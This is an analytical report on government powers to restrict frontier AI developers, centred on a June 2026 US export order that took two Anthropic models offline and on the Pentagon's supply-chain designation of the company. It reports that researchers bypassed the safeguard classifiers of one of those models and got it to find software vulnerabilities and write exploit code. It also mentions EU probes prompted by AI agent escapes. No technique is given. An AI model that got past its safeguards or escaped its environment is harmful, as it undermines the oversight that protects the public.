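# Are National Legal Powers over AI Ever Used?

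## What these powers are and what counts as using them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese, and several governments already have legal powers to restrict those companies. The United States can block exports of AI chips and refuse to buy from a supplier it distrusts. The European Union can take a model off its market. Chinese regulators can suspend a chatbot whose maker skipped the required registration. Each can act without another government's consent. Whether they actually use these powers bears on the common worry in AI policy that no country will restrain AI developers until the others agree to do the same.

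A unilateral power is legal authority that one jurisdiction can use without the consent of any other, even if it must consult them first. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, printed in govinfo's *Title 50* of the US Code, requires the president to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in setting up matching controls. For emerging technologies, the act also requires the secretary of state to propose each control to the international export-control groups. If a group has not adopted the proposal after three years, American officials may decide whether to continue with "unilateral export controls", so the American control can stay in place even if every ally refuses to match it. The EU counts as a single jurisdiction because the European Commission, its executive, supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states and does not need the agreement of anyone outside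 the Union.

### From chips to customers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, so a government can act before the model exists by controlling who gets the chips. The US Commerce Department does this through both public rules and "is-informed" letters, which each tell one company that it now needs a license for named exports. The department has sent such letters "fairly regularly" to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It does not publish the letters, which often come before a public restriction on the same buyers.

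Existing law is weakest on the training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. The EU's AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The safety lab Apollo Research argues that the exemption ends once a company deploys a system internally, so the Act would cover a model that only the company's own staff use. In October 2026, a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so courts may have to decide whether even that exception holds. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI similarly exclude companies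 that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

The American law that most plausibly gives the government power over a training run is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era legal survey by LawAI, describes how officials might use it. They could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet certain conditions, or order the other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous frontier models. LawAI thought this unlikely and called it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No administration had used the allocation authority since the Cold War. Officials used the related power to prioritize contracts during the Covid-19 pandemic, but they did so to get masks and ventilators made, not to stop production.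 A president who tried to use the Act to halt a training run would face a dispute over what it allows.

Release is easier to control as long as the model stays on the developer's own computers. Customers then use it over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model, and the developer can switch the service off. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and no order can recover every copy. LawAI notes that US export rules generally do not cover published software anyway.

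Blocking a model's release deprives the company of a future product, but cutting off access to a released model also affects people who already depend on it. The US export-control order of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals from two released models made by the American developer Anthropic. The company disabled both for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

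Governments are also customers, and a US agency can use a supply-chain designation, a finding that a supplier's products are a security risk, to exclude the supplier from its contracts. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in early 2026. The supplier can still sell its model to everyone else. For a company with few government customers, the designation may matter mostly as a signal to private buyers.

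### Older laws and laws written for AI

Legislators wrote the EU AI Act with AI in mind, and Chinese regulators did the same with the Interim Measures. The American federal powers and European data-protection law are older and more general, so officials have to fit AI into categories designed for other things.

Export control can fit AI awkwardly. As Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, its rules assume an identifiable item that passes from one party to another. A model behind an API answers anyone who calls it, so it is hard to say whether the export is the weights, the act of answering or the capability. The June letter cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first is the section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging and foundational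 technologies, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by informing a single person that an export needs a license. The second is a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Both grounds have problems. Under the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would grant authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The statute poses a further difficulty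 because its interim controls apply to technologies identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period according to the text on govinfo.

An older law has the advantage of speed. The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly everything done under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US agencies make rules and how courts review them, as the govinfo text shows. The Commerce Department can therefore act without a public consultation, and a challenger has fewer arguments in court. A challenger can still argue that the department went beyond what Congress authorized, and a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada has sued on that ground, among others.

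The EU AI Act avoids the problem of definition because it specifies what its powers apply to. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A demand for risk mitigation must rest on an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of taking further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to settlements in EU competition cases.

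The European route has more safeguards but can still be quick. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it, and the provider gets at least 21 days to answer. The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, up to and including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. For this it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act. The Court of Justice can review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

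### Stopping a model and inspecting it

Many laws on frontier AI give no one the power to stop a model. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. RAISE also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the Illinois law requires third-party evaluations. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found no shutdown provision in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The federal government's pre-release testing scheme, also from June 2026, is voluntary.

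These laws may still change what companies do, since it is easier to hold a company to a promise it has published. But they do not let officials issue orders against a model, so counting them with powers to order a model withdrawn would overstate what governments can do.

The AI Act combines both kinds of authority. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, impose a fine or have the model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with the formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not by itself stop the model from running, and a rich enough company might simply pay it.

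### When a power counts as used

Using a power means issuing a binding order. Requests, threats and investigations do not count. Article 93 of the AI Act is a borderline case because it refers only to "requesting" measures. But a provider that ignores such a request faces the full fine under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, so the request is effectively binding and it makes sense to count it as a use of power. The Commission's formal demands for information are also binding, but they count as investigation because their purpose is to gather information and the model stays on the market while the provider answers. The Commission sent its first such demands on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

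A power can be in any of five states:

- **Dormant:** it is in force and no official has ever exercised it.
- **Threatened:** officials have told a particular party that they will use it, and have neither done so nor dropped the idea.
- **Exercised:** a binding order is in effect.
- **Withdrawn:** the government has lifted its own order. The Commerce Department did this with the June letter by the end of that month, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).
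- **Struck down:** a court has voided the order.

Officials who withdraw a letter keep the authority to send it again. If a court strikes the letter down over a flaw in the paperwork, the government can fix the flaw and start over, but if the judge holds that the statute never covered AI models, the government loses the power until the legislature restores it. Whether a power is dormant also depends on what it is applied to. Before June 2026, is-informed letters were routine for chips but had never been used for access to a model, so the statute was dormant for models even though officials regularly used it for chips.

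How often these powers appear to be used depends heavily on whether one counts orders or threats. Suppose a regulator gives ten developers a month to fix a safety fault or lose access to its market. Nine fix it, but the tenth refuses, receives an order and fights it in court for two years. Someone who counts orders will find one use of the power, which achieved little, while someone who counts threats will find ten, nine of which worked within a month. If the tenth developer had also complied, there would have been no order, and anyone counting only orders would conclude that the power was dormant.

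The table lists the main powers that can stop a model or restrict its supply, and the status of each as it applies to AI developers.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | What it can stop | Review | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Commerce secretary | Technology essential to national security, or risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Chip exports; foreign access to a model (contested) | Most ordinary court review excluded | Exercised on models and withdrawn, June 2026 |
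| US Defense Production Act, Title I | President, through six agencies | Needs of national defense | Chip supply and, in theory, training | Federal courts | No allocation order since the Cold War, per LawAI |
| US supply-chain statutes (10 U.S.C. 3252, 41 U.S.C. 4713) | Defense or service secretary; any agency head | Risk of sabotage or subversion through a supplier's product | Government purchases | Section 3252 can bar it; section 4713 cases go to a federal appeals court | Exercised early 2026; in litigation that July |
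| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Availability in the EU | Court of Justice | Dormant; applicable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach | Availability in the EU | Court of Justice | Dormant |
| EU data-protection regulation (GDPR), Article 58 | National data-protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | Processing of that data | National courts | Exercised in Italy, 2023 and 2025 |
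| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Missing security assessment or registration, or another breach | Public service in mainland China | Administrative appeal or lawsuit | In force since August 2023; registration routine |

Some entries in the table are less settled than they look. The Defense Production Act depends on periodic renewal by Congress, and the 2019 renewal lasted until September 2025. The litigation over the supply-chain designation was under way when Mondaq's *License To Model* described it in the summer of 2026. The two EU entries rest partly on a Commission spokesperson's remark, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that by early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" in its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI. The data-protection power covers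 personal data rather than models as such, but a chatbot handles personal data in almost every conversation, so a ban on processing that data can shut down the service in a country just as a recall would.

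## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide because of a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter. Mondaq notes that the Commerce Department had sent letters of the same kind to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China, but this one concerned a service that people were already using.

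### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They are the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests. The classifiers pass most questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, less capable model. Mythos 5 has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

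Anthropic expected people to attack the safeguards. In its launch announcement, it reported that outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked uses. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that preventing them entirely was probably impossible. The US government had also helped to test Fable 5. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

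Within three days, officials in Washington learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon has a stake in the model's success because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The warning reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

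Accounts differ on what officials did before they sent the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that they asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, contrasts this with the company's version, in which a tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of the problem by the time it shut the models down. It called the order a misunderstanding and mentioned no earlier request. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order, and the complaint that it came without warning is much weaker.

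Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. He wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording comes from a copy that Bloomberg obtained, as reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. He cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but he did not explain what had prompted the order.

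Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane lawyers representing a customer that had sued over the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight. Anthropic's other models kept running.

### Why Americans lost the models too

The order covered only foreigners, but US export law defines that term broadly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organizations incorporated abroad. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore barred Anthropic from giving access to the models to a Canadian engineer in California on a temporary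 work visa, or to its own foreign employees.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the legal status of the person behind each request. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and staff of several nationalities can use a single business account. Because the order took effect immediately and mistakes carried criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply that evening was to shut everyone out.

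The order therefore worked as a domestic recall, even though export law gives the Commerce Department no general authority over what an American company sells to Americans. Two weeks later officials exempted whole organizations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Perhaps they could have done this from the start for Mythos 5, since only a small group of approved organizations had access to it.

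Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept away some of the researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used section 4817 before. That section has no fixed list of countries. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what purpose, when deciding how strict a control should be. The control can also cover other countries.

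Before using section 4817, however, the government must identify the technology through the interagency process. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would keep it from spreading. Even a hurried inquiry would take longer than the three days between the release of Fable 5 and the order.

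The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is faster. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports because there is an "unacceptable risk" of a military-intelligence end use. The bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds the countries on two other US restriction lists. Anthropic could have applied for a license, but the bureau reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

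The regulation also defines "military-intelligence end use" more narrowly than people would in ordinary speech. The term covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, most of them on US arms lists, in support of a foreign armed service's intelligence organization. It would be dangerous for a Russian military hacker to use Fable 5 to find holes in a bank's software, but this would fall under the definition only if the hacker's tools counted as one of those items. The Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

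Lutnick's order may have cited both provisions to cover the gaps in each. The military-intelligence rule allows the bureau to act at once, but only against a danger connected to particular countries. Section 4817 can support a worldwide control, but only after the government has identified the technology. The order was both immediate and worldwide, a combination that neither provision clearly allows.

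### Can a hosted model be exported?

Export rules apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. A model's weights would fit that definition most easily, because they are files that someone can copy and take abroad. The Biden administration had controlled weights under a rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so, as Rozenshtein explains, a control on them would have affected only the company's own foreign staff.

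Lutnick instead restricted the models themselves, which the department had never treated as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

Rozenshtein suggests a way to fill that gap. A model's answers are also information, and an answer that helps someone build or run a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology. This approach avoids a dispute about whether using a model amounts to receiving it, since the user clearly receives the answer. But as the Harvard Law Review objects, Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not single out any kind of answer. And answers that no one has asked for yet are at most potential technology.

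A rule about dangerous answers would also allow harmless ones. Anthropic already used classifiers to try to separate the two, so under this theory a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the classifiers did not work well enough. The company and the government disagreed about whether they did.

### Is remote access an export?

Even if a model is a controlled item, someone who sends it a question never receives the model, and for years the department's advisory opinions treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The department also explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, because the technology stays hidden. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

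The government could reply that a developer with access to a model can come close to possessing it through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models this way, and Fable 5 had a classifier to detect such attempts. The reply would be awkward for Anthropic, which has reason to stress the danger of distillation when it argues for restrictions on Chinese developers.

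Existing rules suggest that the chance of distilling a model is a weak reason to call every conversation with it a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code, which people write, from its object code, which a computer runs. Engineers can do this with effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover handing over object code.

The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access, passed the House in January 2026. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but under a different statute, which covers transactions as well as exports.

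Another possible argument for Anthropic was that the model fell under an exemption for widely available software. The Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it fits badly with the point about remote access. If customers never received the model, Anthropic can hardly say it distributed the model to them widely.

### Can a rule about named countries cover the world?

The military-intelligence regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. Officials could therefore argue that an account in Paris is a risk if its owner might pass answers on to Russian military intelligence. Because the service is open to the public, they could make the same argument about an account anywhere. But according to Mayer Brown in Mondaq, a worldwide license requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

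The argument about diversion would also justify restricting Americans, who could pass on an answer as easily as Canadians could. But the regulation gives no authority over an American using the service at home. The order dealt with the risk from Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Canadians.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein judged that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The Harvard Law Review, writing after the letter was published, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The objection about remote access is probably the hardest for the government to answer, because it rests on the department's own earlier readings of its rules. The department can change those readings, but it would have to explain why it did so in a private letter.

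### Who assessed the danger

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order at a House budget hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, asked whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but Kessler would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, attributing the decision to an official evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models in another part of the department, was responsible for that evaluation.

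Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. This reply is reasonable for the military-intelligence regulation, whose text gives the decision to the bureau alone. It does not address section 4817, under which the interagency process determines, at a much earlier stage, which technologies the secretary may control.

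Four members of Congress had raised that point a month before. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions on June 18. Liccardo's office announced the letter in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) and published the questions in full in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

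The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-comment process, though they cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for it. They asked what tests the finding of risk was based on and who had run them. They also asked whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault before issuing the order. Several questions were about how the company could get the restriction lifted and who would decide.

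The members requested a response by June 26. Kessler later answered some of their questions in public testimony, naming CAISI as the assessor and confirming that there had been no interagency review. He defended the lack of a review as lawful, but that did not settle the members' question about section 4817. He also told the committee that other companies now knew what tools the department had.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop a dangerous release, provided that the law set out an open and fair procedure based on technical evidence. It said the order did not meet that standard. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly proposed that the government be able to block a model that third-party assessment had found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. An is-informed letter includes neither the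 outside assessment nor the protections.

The concern about favoritism had some basis. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Yet on June 19, President Trump said he did not see the company as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). None of this establishes why officials singled out Fable 5, but a published standard would have made it easier to test the suspicion of favoritism.

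### How the models came back

Talks began almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials nearly every day. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The organizations included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were more worried about unknown users than about the model's abilities. At the time, OpenAI was also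 limiting its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future releases, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

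The government appears to have lifted a restriction in exchange for promises. It is hard to tell how much the order added to those promises, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years and describes its commitments as a mixture of that earlier work and new proposals. The additions include dedicated staff and a significant share of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this might have come about anyway through the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had set up by executive order on June 2. Anthropic probably would not have introduced the new classifier so soon without the order, since it considered the reported behavior a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

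### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only direct challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It said the shutdown threatened its existence because competitors would gain ground it could not recover, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set aside the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

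According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some economic controls to protect free expression.

The Harvard Law Review describes the protection for informational materials as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But the U.S. Code bars the secretary from using section 4817 to control any technology described in the sanctions provision that contains this protection. Legion's argument might therefore have weakened one of Lutnick's two legal grounds, even if it left the military-intelligence regulation intact.

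No judge ruled on the dispute. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion but was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with the department that could restore its product and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, so a quick agreement was probably worth more to it than a favorable judgment months later.

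No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful, and that uncertainty helps the government. If it can impose an order, obtain concessions and withdraw the order within three weeks, those with the best reason to sue will often lose interest before a court rules on its legality. A request for an emergency injunction could still force an earlier decision, but a plaintiff would have to file it in the first days.

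### Speed, evidence and the price of a mistake

The order's main advantage was its speed. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument an export lawyer might make for the order. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners access to serious hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because attackers might need only a weekend to exploit it and hearings could take a month.

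The evidence looks weaker in hindsight. When Anthropic tried the tasks in the Amazon report on other systems, every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help with this task from a Chinese model, despite the order. Anthropic had a stake in the result, and it tested only the tasks in the report, so the comparison cannot rule out that the same technique would have unlocked something worse. But Anthropic also states that CAISI, the office Kessler credited with assessing the risk, tested both the original safeguards, which had supposedly failed, and the new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

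This doesn't make the first evening's decision unreasonable, since officials had to act before they knew how the tests would turn out. The length of the suspension is harder to justify. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had already confirmed other models could match what was in the report. Checking that claim should not have taken 18 days, although negotiating the company's commitments may have taken that long.

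The order disrupted the work of many people who had nothing to do with the suspected danger. The UK's AI Security Institute, an allied government's testing body, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. According to Spencer Fane, the suspension fell into a gap in business customers' contracts because it lasted longer than the brief outages that service credits usually cover but may have been too short to let customers terminate. Fable 5 users still face a minor inconvenience because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

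Restoring the service was technically simple because the models had never left Anthropic's control. But the legal position had changed since June 11. In the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms of the commitments had still not been disclosed in mid-July, according to Spencer Fane, so a customer deciding whether to build a product on Fable 5 could not tell what might cause another shutdown.

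## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier

Anthropic negotiated an end to the June export dispute, but three months before the export order it had sued the Pentagon over its exclusion as a supplier. Judges have therefore ruled in detail on how far the US government can go against an AI developer when the government is acting as a customer, and two courts reached opposite results. The purpose of the exclusion was unusual for a security measure, because officials wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its model.

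### The ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials accepted these limits for about two years. They gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California in one of the company's two lawsuits.

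That fall the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left him less room to compromise.

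Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

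The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude make sense as bargaining, since Anthropic had reason to fear both, but they imply contradictory views of the company. To exclude Anthropic, Hegseth had to find that using Claude endangered national security, but to compel it, he would have had to argue that national security required Claude. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, but if officials feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with its model, forcing the company to keep supplying it would have left them just as exposed. The federal court for the Northern District of California later cited the threat of compulsion, which Hegseth never carried out, as evidence that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage.

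Amodei publicly refused the clause on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

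The department prepared its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

### The two statutes

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two procurement statutes at once. The government had never before publicly designated a US company under such laws, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The two statutes differ in most respects, but both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

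| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Defense or service secretary | Head of any agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting it | The same first two, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What officials can ban | The supplier's products in national security systems, including those that contractors provide | The supplier's contracts with the agency and subcontracts for the agency's work |
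| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Where to sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. Most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing, which may be why Congress relied on internal checks instead. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth used Michael's memo instead, and he did not discuss any milder measures in his letters to the committees.

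Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has an exception for urgent cases. An agency head can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections as soon as practicable afterwards, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth invoked this exception. The department later reconsidered and reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). An interagency review could extend a section 4713 exclusion to civilian agencies, according to Newsmax.

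Neither statute allowed Hegseth to make military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded this in California and did not defend that part of his post, although he never withdrew it.

Anthropic had to split its challenge because section 4713 cases go straight to the appeals court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. It filed both cases on March 9. The California court blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders on March 26. The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation, so it stayed in force throughout the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

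### "Adversary" and "manipulate"

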